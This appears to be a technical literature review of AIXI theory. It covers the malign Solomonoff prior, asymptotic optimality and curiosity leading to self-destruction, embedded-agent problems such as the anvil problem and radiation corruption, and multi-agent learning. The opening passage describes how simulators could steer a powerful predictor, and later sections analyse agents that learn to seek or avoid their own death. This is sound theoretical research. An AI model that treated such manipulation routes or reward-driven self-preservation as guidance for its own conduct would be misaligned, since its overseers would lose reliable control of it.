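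Some participants think that the argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) replaces that part with a more general argument about simulations. In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the danger extends to any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses directly describe its own percepts. If she is right, a robust defense probably requires giving up the Cartesian boundary. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests a version of Solomonoff's method that takes its own physical setting into account, but warns that aliens could target that version with simulations too.

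Xu discusses two easier remedies. A prior that penalizes long running times would give less weight to programs that simulate whole civilizations, though a fast program might still contain reasoners. The other remedy uses the free choice of universal machine, which undermines AIXI's optimality, as a possible protection. If precise historical details determine the machine, the simulators cannot easily predict which prior they need to influence.

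### What would settle the dispute

An invariance theorem for agents would address the problem of rigged machines, but none has been proved. It would define a class of universal machines without mentioning how any agent behaves, and prove that AIXI performs about equally well with every machine in the class in some useful range of environments. Müller's result makes a unique natural machine unlikely, but the theorem would need only a class. That class would have to exclude the machine that keeps AIXI idle, even though this machine can run ordinary programs with only 4 extra bits.

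According to Wyeth, the argument about simulated reasoners depends on whether the laws of the simulators' universe take more bits to describe than a direct pointer to the predictor in ours. Both sides have so far relied on estimates. A worked example in a toy universe, with an actual predictor and simulators, would at least show whether a program that goes through the simulators can be shorter than a direct one.

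## Whether an agent can learn everything and survive

BayesExp overcomes a bad prior because it never permanently stops experimenting. Its guarantee is a form of asymptotic optimality, meaning that the agent's value approaches the best possible value in every environment of a class. AIXI does not meet this standard. Some other agents do, but under mild conditions they eventually take every risk that remains available to them, including fatal ones.

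### The strong and the weak version

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish a strong and a weak version. Let $h_t$ be the history before step $t$, and let

$$\delta_t=V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)$$

be the gap between the best possible value from that point on and the value of the policy $\pi$. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\nu$ of the class, $\delta_t$ approaches 0 with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ approaches 0 as $n$ grows.

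Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another gives the same reward with probability 1/3. An agent that presses the better button except at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies the weak condition in this environment. It fails the strong one because the gap returns to the same positive amount at each of those steps.

Both versions compare the agent with the best policy from its present position, so they don't measure what it could have had if it had acted differently earlier.

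### Why AIXI stops exploring

*Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring, and the result extends to every agent that simply maximizes expected reward under a fixed prior.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how this happens. A safe button always pays 0.5. A doubtful button pays 0 up to some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the doubtful button never starting to pay, 1/4 to it paying from the beginning, and the remaining 1/4 across all later starting points. It discounts rewards by $0.9^k$.

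At first the agent experiments. Trying the doubtful button once, and going back to the safe one if it fails, is worth at least

$$\tfrac14\times1+\tfrac34\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for the safe button alone. But suppose the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button will ever pay has now dropped to 1/103, and another attempt is worth at most

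$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx0.455.$$

The agent therefore never tries again, even if the doubtful button starts paying at step 1,000.

### What a deterministic agent cannot do

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, whatever its rule for exploring, can achieve the strong version in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable way of discounting.

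The proof uses a world with two actions, "up", which gives a reward of 0.5, and "down", which gives 0. With discounting by $0.99^k$, the next 29 steps account for about a quarter of the total weight. An agent that is about to choose "down" 29 times in a row therefore has a value of at most 3/8, while the best possible value is 1/2. A strongly optimal agent can make such a run only finitely many times.

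A second world is identical to the first until after that last run. From then on, once the agent has chosen "down" 29 times in a row, every further "down" earns a reward of 1. The agent receives the same percepts as in the first world, so it acts the same way and never makes those 29 choices in a row. Its value is at most 1/2, while choosing "down" throughout is worth about 0.75, and this gap of about 1/4 is permanent.

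The weak version lets an agent explore forever, as long as it does so less and less often. When rewards are discounted by $0.99^k$, Lattimore and Hutter's agent satisfies this version in all deterministic computable environments. The agent keeps a list of these environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step $k$, it also has a $1/k$ probability of starting a burst of about $\log k$ random actions.

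These bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million steps, but they grow longer without limit. Once they are longer than the stretch of future steps that matters to the agent, each has a small but fixed chance of matching the best policy throughout that stretch. If the agent's current model makes it overlook a better policy, it will eventually discover the error during one of the bursts. This can take an extremely long time. With natural logarithms, the bursts reach 459 steps, the stretch that carries 99% of the weight, only around step $10^{199}$.

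If the agent discounts by $1/(k(k+1))$, even the weak version is impossible. At step $t$, half of the remaining weight falls on the steps from $t$ to $2t$, so the agent looks further ahead over time. A hidden reward may require a run from step 1,000 to step 2,000, or from step 1 million to step 2 million. An agent loses a fixed share of its average reward if it keeps making such runs, but it may miss the hidden reward if it stops. Looking further ahead helps in ergodic Markov decision processes, where almost the same discounting, $1/k^2$, allows Bayesian agents to succeed.

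BayesExp replaces the random bursts of exploration with informative ones. When the information it expects to gain from a burst exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, it acts to learn as much as possible for a period whose length depends on how it discounts future reward. Otherwise it maximizes expected reward, as AIXI does. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance.

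### How Inq meets the strong version

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, proved that an agent can satisfy the strong version after all. Their agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), does so in all computable environments, whether or not they involve chance.

This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because Inq decides at random when to explore. The construction with "up" and "down" needs a last run of 29 "downs", and an agent that acts at random need not have one. Inq can keep making such runs without losing much value because it decides afresh at each step whether to continue. Even in the middle of a run, it will very probably return to the best action it knows. Its value is an expectation over these future decisions, so it stays close to the optimum. The value of an agent locked into a long burst drops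 because the agent knows it is about to lose reward.

Inq also needs a bounded horizon, meaning it does not look further and further ahead as it ages. Discounting by $0.99^k$ meets this condition, but discounting by $1/(k(k+1))$ does not. The proof shows that Inq's predictions become accurate for any fixed number of future steps, but they may not become accurate if the number of steps that matter keeps growing. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal.

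Exploring at random on a simple schedule would not be enough. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ will explore infinitely often, but on two consecutive steps only finitely often. It can also miss anything that is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Inq instead explores more when it expects to learn more.

At each step Inq considers "expeditions" of every length. An expedition of $m$ steps is the plan that maximizes the expected information gain, a measure of how far the results will shift the weights of the agent's hypotheses. Inq follows a given expedition at a given step with probability

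$$\rho=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\times\text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. It also considers expeditions that it could have started up to $m-1$ steps earlier, which gives it some chance of completing each one. The chance is small for long expeditions. For ten steps, the limit is 1/1,100 per step, so Inq completes the whole expedition by this route with a probability below $10^{-30}$.

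The two-lever example shows how Inq differs from AIXI. AIXI never tried the right lever, which had a 1 in 200 chance of being the better one. A single pull would settle the question, and its expected information gain is about 0.045 bits. With $\eta=1$, Inq pulls the right lever with a probability of at least 4.5% at each step, so it finds out within about 22 steps on average. It then has nothing left to learn and stays with the better lever.

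The proof for the full class of computable environments is similar. Cohen and colleagues adjust the universal prior slightly so that the total information Inq can expect to gain in its life is finite. The probability of exploring therefore approaches 0, which can happen only if no expedition is still expected to yield much information. Inq can then predict the results of any course of action over its horizon and choose the best one.

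They also tested an approximate version of Inq in simulated grids where a single cell gave a reward of 1 on 75% of visits. On 10×10 grids, averaged over 50 runs, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On 20×20 grids, Inq and BayesExp did equally well and Thompson sampling did worse. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one. The approximate agents planned only six steps ahead, and Thompson sampling often picked an environment where the reward was further away than that. It then moved at random, whereas Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to visit new cells.

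### Why curiosity is fatal

In these grids a wrong move only delayed the agent. The 2020 paper examines what happens to an asymptotically optimal agent when some mistakes are permanent. Its one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", is that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it never reaches a point after which it receives that reward nearly all the time.

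Under this assumption, if a situation recurs forever and a program can recognize it, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out any computable plan of a fixed number of steps from that situation infinitely often.

Suppose that it did so only 100 times. Then there is another computable world that behaves identically until the 101st attempt and gives a reward of 1 forever afterwards. The agent has the same experience in both worlds, so it never makes the 101st attempt in the second world either. Its value there stays below 1 although 1 is achievable, so it isn't strongly optimal. "No Heaven" is necessary here because an agent that already received nearly the maximum would lose almost nothing by never making the 101st attempt.

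The theorem about destruction follows quickly. An event stays accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon>0$. The agent carries out that plan repeatedly, and the chance that the event has not happened after $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches 0. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For weakly optimal agents, the same holds for events accessible in a fixed share of all steps.

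Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event that something destroys the agent. If that event becomes inaccessible, they describe the agent as incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose many other abilities before it lost the ability to destroy itself. They note that even a pen gives a person this ability. "Incapacitated" fits less well when somebody has removed the danger, and they agree that a chess program isn't incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. The theorem also covers any other accident, so a curious robot that can always burn down the building will eventually do so.

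### A workshop with one trap

Suppose a machine can either work, which gives a reward of 0.5 per step, or flip a switch, which gives a reward of 0 and has a 1% chance of burning out its motor. Without a motor, it receives 0 forever. An agent that knew this would never flip the switch.

A strongly optimal agent can never give up flipping the switch while its motor works, because in some computable world the next flip leads to a reward of 1 forever. The motor has about a 50% chance of surviving 69 flips and about a 1% chance of surviving 459. An agent that gives up after five flips has a 95% chance of keeping its motor, in which case it earns 0.5 forever. But it is not asymptotically optimal, because it would miss the reward of 1 in a world where the sixth flip leads to it.

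The burnt-out machine, however, meets the standard perfectly. Every policy now earns 0, so the best possible value is 0 and the gap is 0. If the motor burns out at step 1,000, the gaps before that add up to at most 500. The average gap over the first million steps is therefore at most 0.0005, and it keeps falling. A policy can thus count as weakly optimal even after entering a trap. But the machine's regret, the total reward it has lost compared with following the best policy from the start, is at least 499,500 by step 1 million.

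Lattimore and Hutter pointed out this defect when they introduced the definitions. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take actions even when it assigns them a very high probability of being extremely harmful or dangerous. In a later experiment, Cohen and colleagues put traps in 10×10 grids, and an agent that fell into one received a penalty of 30 per step forever. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all explored until they fell in.

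The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. Because the standard places no requirement on any finite stretch of time, a strongly optimal agent could behave cautiously for its first billion steps. The result is therefore more useful as an argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal than as a prediction of how long a curious agent will survive.

### Three ways to respond

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that there are no traps. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) shows that the expected gap for Thompson sampling approaches 0 in any countable class that contains the true environment. If the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets some conditions, regret also grows more slowly than time. Leike notes in his thesis that without recovery, even the best policy for discounted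 reward can have regret that grows in proportion to time, because it may accept a large later loss for a small early gain.

Cohen and colleagues object that assuming a world without traps is more dangerous than most simplifications. A method designed for bell-shaped noise often fails only slightly when the noise has another shape, but a method that ignores the possibility of traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them.

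Another response is to ask only that an agent maximize expected reward under the universal prior, as AIXI's defenders do, for instance in *From AGI to ASI*. This weaker standard lets an agent refuse an experiment that looks too risky. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out. The drawback of this standard is that the prior alone determines which experiments look too risky.

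A weaker standard can also allow a small permanent gap from optimal performance. *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces AIQI, which predicts the future reward of each action without a model of the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but at each step it has a fixed probability of acting at random. Its gap eventually stays below any margin chosen in advance, provided that its hypotheses include the true odds of its future rewards, which depend on its own policy. The same random exploration repairs an earlier proof for Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behavior instead of planning.

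A margin doesn't make exploration safe. For a margin of 0.1 and discounting by $0.99^k$, the theorem requires that the agent act randomly at most once in 10,000 steps on average. At that maximum rate, AIQI would flip the switch in the workshop by chance about once in 20,000 steps, and its motor would last no more than about 2 million steps on average.

The remaining response is to rely on a mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that an agent that can ask a mentor for help performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations.

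### What a satisfactory standard would have to deliver

A satisfactory standard would count a trap as a failure, so it would have to measure losses from the beginning of the agent's life. But it could not require the agent to get as much reward as a fully informed agent, because no policy can guarantee a good result in the "Heaven or Hell" problem that Plaut and colleagues describe, or with the box whose first press settles all rewards. It would have to compare the agent's performance with something achievable, such as the best use of the information the agent had, or the performance of a mentor.

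The standard would also have to let an agent leave some things untried. The argument about the 101st attempt applies whenever a guarantee covers every computable world, because one of those worlds always rewards the next attempt. A safer guarantee would have to exclude some of these worlds, and someone would have to justify which ones. The standard would also need to distinguish warranted caution from unwarranted fear before the agent has experienced the danger, since a dogmatic prior makes AIXI avoid harmless actions and asymptotic optimality makes an agent try fatal ones.

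Finally, it would have to address a finite lifetime. Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice people care more about an agent's behavior in the near future than in the limit. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues knew of no guarantee for all computable environments that was stronger than matching a mentor, except ones that doomed the agent to destruction or incapacity.

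## Whether the boundary between agent and world matters

The machine in the workshop could burn out its motor, but no accident there could damage the program that chose its actions. A real machine can also wreck the computer that runs its program. AIXI's model of the world cannot represent such an accident, because it treats the agent's choices as inputs from outside. The practical question is whether AIXI, or something close to it, could still learn to avoid the damage.

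### The anvil and the radiation room

In a 2008 blog comment, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and AIXItl would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". Fox, in *Anvil Problem*, traces this mistake to the maximum over actions that AIXI's formula takes at every future step. The formula therefore assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action up to its horizon, even if something has destroyed its hardware by then.

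Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step by working and would earn a one-time 0.6 for dropping an anvil on its own computer. It discounts by $0.99^k$ and has no evidence that the anvil affects anything else. Dropping the anvil and then working seems to be worth 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.501, slightly more than the 0.5 for always working. But the robot would never work again after dropping the anvil, so the true value is 0.006.

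AIXI can represent part of this danger. Its hypotheses include worlds in which every reward is 0 once the anvil has fallen, whatever the agent does, and if it gave those worlds enough weight, it would leave the anvil alone. But it cannot represent that the anvil would change AIXI's choices. Watching anvils crush other computers therefore gives it little reason to avoid anvils, because in its model no computer produces its choices.

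Wyeth discusses a related case that Samuel Alexander suggested. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and in some rooms the radiation flips bits in its circuits and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its actions but never predicts them and so cannot learn that the plan will fail.

Suppose that sweeping the room earns 1, smashing the equipment earns 0 and waiting outside earns 0.5. In the room, the robot smashes things nine times out of ten when it has decided to sweep. After ten visits, its history contains nine smashes that earned 0 and one sweep that earned 1. AIXI correctly concludes that sweeping earns 1 and smashing earns 0. It plans to go in and sweep, and values this plan at 1 when the true value is 0.1. On-policy convergence doesn't correct the error, because the theorem concerns the policy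 that produces the history, and AIXI is evaluating the uncorrupted policy when the corrupted one produced the history.

Wyeth and Hutter devised a repair that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step, the agent recalculates what it must have decided at each earlier step and records those decisions in its history in place of the actions that occurred. The robot's history now shows ten decisions to sweep, one of which was rewarded. The robot learns that deciding to sweep in that room is worth about 0.1, and it stays outside. AIXI can now learn about the corruption as it would any other fact about the environment. But the repair relies on the agent reproducing its old decisions exactly. An approximation that gained computing power might recalculate them differently and mistake its own earlier errors for radiation damage.

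### Agents that can die

Another approach is to change the formula. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, let universal agents rewrite their own code. An agent could then turn itself into a program that was no longer able to pursue its goal, and they called such agents mortal. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper, also let the environment read and overwrite the code, as the two did again when they defined the space-embedded agent. The value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ becomes

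$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\bigr],\qquad h'=hao,$$

where $\rho$ gives the predicted probability of each observation $o$, $u$ is the utility of the history so far and $w$ is the weight of the current step. Each observation includes $c$, the code that the environment has left in place, and $c(h')$ is the action this code will output next. AIXI's formula has the best available action in that position. If the agent expects the anvil to leave a program that does nothing, the new formula values dropping it at 0.006 instead of 0.501.

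Knowing that it is mortal can make an agent too timid. Ring and Orseau describe an agent whose only goal is to keep its original code, in an environment where one action deletes that code for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent gives enough weight to this possibility, it never tries the action again, so it cannot find out whether the action has become harmless. AIXI stops exploring for the same reason. Orseau and Ring later showed that when the environment can also alter the agent's memory, truly random behavior is sometimes the only optimal behavior.

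AIXI's own mixture includes hypotheses under which the percepts may stop, which resembles death. It has to include them because no algorithm can separate the programs that will keep producing percepts from those that won't. If a hypothesis gives the only two possible next percepts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the probabilities fall 0.1 short of 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies at this step, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

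Martin and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing reward behaves exactly as if death were a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Nobody wrote this 0 into the agent, but it affects whether the agent prefers to live. Suppose that staying alive gives a reward of 0.2 at every step. An agent that knows this prefers life, since 0.2 is more than 0. Adding a constant to all rewards normally doesn't change behavior, but if the designers subtract 1 from every reward, life gives −0.8 per step while death still gives 0, so the agent chooses death at the first opportunity. More generally, Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative.

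AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying using only data from steps it survived. Suppose it starts with equal weights on a safe world and a world that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. It first estimates a 5% chance of dying at the next step. After it survives 20 steps, the dangerous hypothesis has lost most of its weight, since $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$, and the estimate is down to about 1%. This is true even if the agent is in the dangerous world, where its real chance of dying at the next step is still 10%. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate for its actual course of action approaches 0 whatever the true risk, while its estimate for actions it avoids can stay high.

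In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability has much to do with death, and they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A hypothesis might instead stop making predictions, and the missing probability would then represent ignorance about what comes next. An agent could assume the worst continuation and maximize its expected utility under that assumption.

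The two interpretations can recommend opposite actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the payment. Step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the interaction is death, always taking action 2 is worth

$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23,$$

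so the safe action is better. If it is ignorance, the worst continuation pays 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest reward there is. Action 2 is then worth 4/3 and action 1 still only 1.

When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, so the two interpretations agree. Assuming the worst also removes the oddity about shifted rewards, since the worst continuation's rewards shift with all the others. Wyeth and Hutter concede, however, that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. Neither interpretation solves the anvil problem, because AIXI would still need some reason to connect the anvil with the end of its percepts.

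### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

The most direct way to put AIXI into its own model is to have it use Solomonoff's method to predict the whole history, including its own actions. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter investigated the question because Wyeth could find no solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent. They called the modified agent joint AIXI.

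Joint AIXI learns from its own actions as well as from what it perceives. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weights, and one gives a probability of 0.9 to the agent pressing the left button while the other gives 0.1. If the agent presses left, AIXI's weights stay equal, because its hypotheses take actions as given, but joint AIXI's weight on the first hypothesis rises to 0.9. Learning from its own actions could be useful in a world that contains copies of the agent, where its choice is evidence about theirs.

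Joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its own actions come from a source outside its hypothesis class, and Solomonoff's theorem no longer applies. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about these actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

They tested the agent on perhaps the simplest possible environment, which returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. AIXI learns this environment for the same reason Solomonoff's predictor learns a computable sequence: the probability its mixture gives to the correct percepts never falls below the environment's prior weight.

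Joint AIXI has no such floor. A hypothesis about the whole history must assign probabilities to the actions too, so "the reward copies the action" is not a complete hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter adapted an earlier theorem about predicting selected bits of a sequence to show that, for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards falls to 0. On those sequences, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action it has just taken. The adversary can cause this only with an incomputable sequence of actions.

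The failure depends on the mixture's probabilities summing to less than 1. If joint AIXI's mixture gives 0.6 to the matching reward and 0.1 to the other, normalization divides both by their sum, 0.7, which raises the first to about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the mixture is normalized at every step, its probability for the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment within AIXI's class, as long as the percepts continue. This holds whatever actions the adversary picks. The result doesn't establish how long the learning takes, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance.

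They also mention a different mixture, which updates the weight of each hypothesis about the whole history based only on how well it predicted the percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's does, so it does learn the copying environment. But these updates leave out the evidence in the agent's own actions, and using that evidence was the main attraction of joint AIXI.

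Wyeth and Hutter have proved that joint AIXI lacks AIXI's guarantee, but they have not shown that it would behave badly. In a working agent the policy picks the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI's policy ever produces a sequence as unlucky as the adversary's.

### Trusting one's future self

An agent that predicts its own actions no longer has to assume that it will act well in the future. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, designed such an agent, Self-AIXI, because planning takes a lot of computation. Some game-playing programs reduce this computation by training a network to predict the moves that their own search would choose. Self-AIXI goes further and replaces planning entirely with self-prediction.

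It has two separate mixtures, $\xi$ over environments and $\zeta$ over the policies it might be following. Its rule is

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Each choice is at least as good as the behavior predicted so far, and $\zeta$ then learns from it. In experiments with simplified versions, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others. Catt and colleagues also proved that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's, but the proof needs an extra condition.

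Wyeth uses an example from another researcher, Diffractor, to show what can go wrong. An agent on an island would like to move to a better one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps in, because its plan includes swimming. Self-AIXI first predicts what it would do in the water. If its self-model gives swimming a probability of only 0.4, jumping is worth 0.4 and the agent stays where it is. Once in the water, it would compare swimming with sinking and swim, but it never enters the water, so its estimate of 0.4 is never corrected.

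The extra condition in the proof rules out cases like this one. An agent's shortfall is the gap between the best possible value and the value of its own predicted behavior. Roughly, the condition requires the shortfall after the least favorable next action to be less than $1/\gamma$ times the shortfall after the agent's actual next action, on average. If the agent discounts by $0.99^k$, the first can be only about 1% larger than the second. In the example, the shortfall is 0.5 on the island and 0.6 in the water, which is 20% larger.

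Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in some exotic cases. Wyeth thinks assuming it essentially means assuming the conclusion. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), nobody has shown that the condition holds for any combination of policies and environments. The paper does close another gap in the proof, the assumption that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. It does this by giving the agent a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device.

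*A Model-Free Universal AI* repairs the proof with random exploration, which makes the condition unnecessary. If the agent acts at random with probability 0.01 at each step and there are two actions, it jumps into the water by accident about once in 200 steps, discovers that it swims, and corrects its self-model. More generally, it has at least a one in 8 million chance of carrying out any given three-step plan, so predictions that become accurate for its real behavior must also become accurate for every short alternative. But the agent also acts at random in the water, where this gives it a 0.5% chance of sinking.

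Wyeth's candidate, self-reflective AIXI, combines joint AIXI's single mixture over whole histories with Self-AIXI's method of choosing one action at a time. It also has a reflective oracle, which brings its own actions within its hypothesis class, so there is no longer a reason to treat them as an adversary's. It can handle the radiation room without a special fix because it predicts what it will do there. If the radiation always leaves every action some fixed chance of occurring, its estimates of each action's value become accurate in the limit, and its choices become nearly optimal.

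Wyeth also shows that, given the oracle, this agent's mixture and Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures agree up to a constant factor. Separating agent from environment in the design then affects only the starting weights, which evidence can override. With or without that separation, the agent can learn whether the world affects its decisions.

The swimmer is still a problem. Wyeth hoped to solve it with a theorem that enough self-trust makes the agent nearly optimal, but he has since marked the theorem as broken. It required a deterministic environment and an agent that gives a weight near 1 to the hypothesis that it is in this environment and will follow its own policy. The proof fails because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth doubts the theorem is true as stated, though a special choice of oracle might rescue it.

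An agent's trust in itself can fail to help for the same reason that the agent with two paths went left for fear of a cosmic ray. Suppose the swimmer is 99.9% sure that it will follow its own policy and stay on land. Its estimate of what would happen if it jumped depends only on the remaining 0.1% of its probability. If it expects to sink in those cases, it stays on land and misses half of the available reward, even though its trust in itself was justified.

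Better prediction doesn't remove this difficulty. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict a universe that contains them, and under certain assumptions their predictions converge to the truth. But an agent that stays on the island already predicts its own future perfectly. Wyeth suspects an inherent trade-off between planning future actions and predicting them. An agent that plans them all trusts itself enough to jump into the water, but it also walks into the radiation room. If it predicts them instead, it can avoid the room but may never swim.

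### Learning the danger from experience

Wyeth thinks that a practical approximation of AIXI could learn about many of these dangers in the ordinary way. His example is a game that Nate Soares devised against AIXI. A box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one, but an agent can crack it open and take all ten by doing a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Soares argued that AIXI cannot understand the game because it does not model its thinking as taking place in hardware that heats up.

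Wyeth replies that if the approximation controls which calculations its hardware runs, then starting a long calculation is an action with observable results, and the agent will learn that it produces heat. If the approximation doesn't control them, he considers the game somewhat unfair, but the agent can still predict that it will heat up if it has experience of similar situations. He thinks the objection is better if overheating corrupts the agent's decisions, because the game then becomes another radiation room.

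This is a good answer to dangers that an agent can first experience in a mild form. A robot that has lost an hour's work to an overheated processor has evidence about overheating. The anvil would destroy the agent the first time, so the agent would have to generalize from milder accidents. Its designers could arrange some, for instance by briefly disturbing its circuits under supervision. An agent that records its own decisions, as hardened AIXI does, could then learn that certain physical events make its actions differ from its decisions. Without such a record, it would learn only that the resulting actions were bad.

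A machine can also learn more from experience about damage to itself than about improvement. It can observe what it does with some of its circuits switched off, but not what it would do with ten times its present computing power. Wyeth and Hutter regard it as an open question how even an AIXI with a reflective oracle would treat the chance to improve itself repeatedly.

### What would settle the dispute

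No one has shown whether joint AIXI's own policy ever produces the kind of action sequence on which its predictions fail. A proof that it never does, together with a bound on how fast it learns in environments that involve chance, would give joint AIXI much of what AIXI gains from the Cartesian boundary. An example in which its own actions mislead it would prove the usual assumption that it fails.

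A theorem for agents that predict themselves would have to handle the island and the radiation room with the same rule. It would have to state a condition on the agent's initial beliefs that designers can check, and prove that any agent meeting it jumps when it would in fact swim and stays out of rooms where it would in fact misbehave. Random exploration comes closest so far, but it requires the agent to keep making random moves even where one could be fatal.

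An experiment would test the argument about experience better than a theorem would. Researchers could train approximations of AIXI, with and without hardened AIXI's record of decisions, in a simulated world where minor accidents corrupt their actions for a few steps. They could then introduce a permanent accident that no agent has met before. If both kinds of agent avoid it on the first encounter, Wyeth's reply holds for at least some permanent accidents. If only the agents with the record avoid it, the standard model of agent and environment is missing something that experience alone doesn't supply.

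## Whether the theory can cover other agents

Another agent may act on what it expects a robot to do, whereas radiation damages the robot's circuits in the same way whatever the robot plans. The robot's best action may in turn depend on what the other agent does. The single-agent theorems don't exclude other agents, because they treat everything outside the agent as its environment. But they require the agent's hypotheses to include the true environment, and AIXI's hypotheses don't include it when it contains another agent as powerful as AIXI.

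### Two AIXIs in one world

Suppose two AIXIs play matching pennies. In each round, both players choose heads or tails. The matcher gets a reward of 1 if the choices match, and the mismatcher gets 1 if they differ. Neither player's policy is among the other's hypotheses, so on-policy convergence no longer guarantees that either will learn to predict the other.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing policy to the class doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the matcher considers only opponents that always play heads, so it always plays heads too. A mismatcher that expects heads will always play tails, a policy the matcher hasn't considered. If the matcher adds "always tails" with a weight of 60%, its best opening move becomes tails, and the mismatcher's expectations are wrong. Each addition changes the other player's best reply. A solution needs a class of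 policies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 what such a class would make possible. They studied games that repeat forever, in which the players see all past actions and know their own payoffs. Each player plays a best reply to its beliefs about the others' policies. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they give some weight to what the others actually do, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small margin by changing its own policy while the others kept theirs.

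For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kalai and Lehrer gave a class of policies that contains a best response to any prior over the class. Each policy cooperates until a certain step, or until either player defects, and then defects forever. For example, a player who is almost sure that the opponent will start defecting at step 10 should start at step 9, which is another policy in the class. The example covers only that one game. The class of all policies is too large to be useful, because no prior can give a positive weight to each of uncountably many policies.

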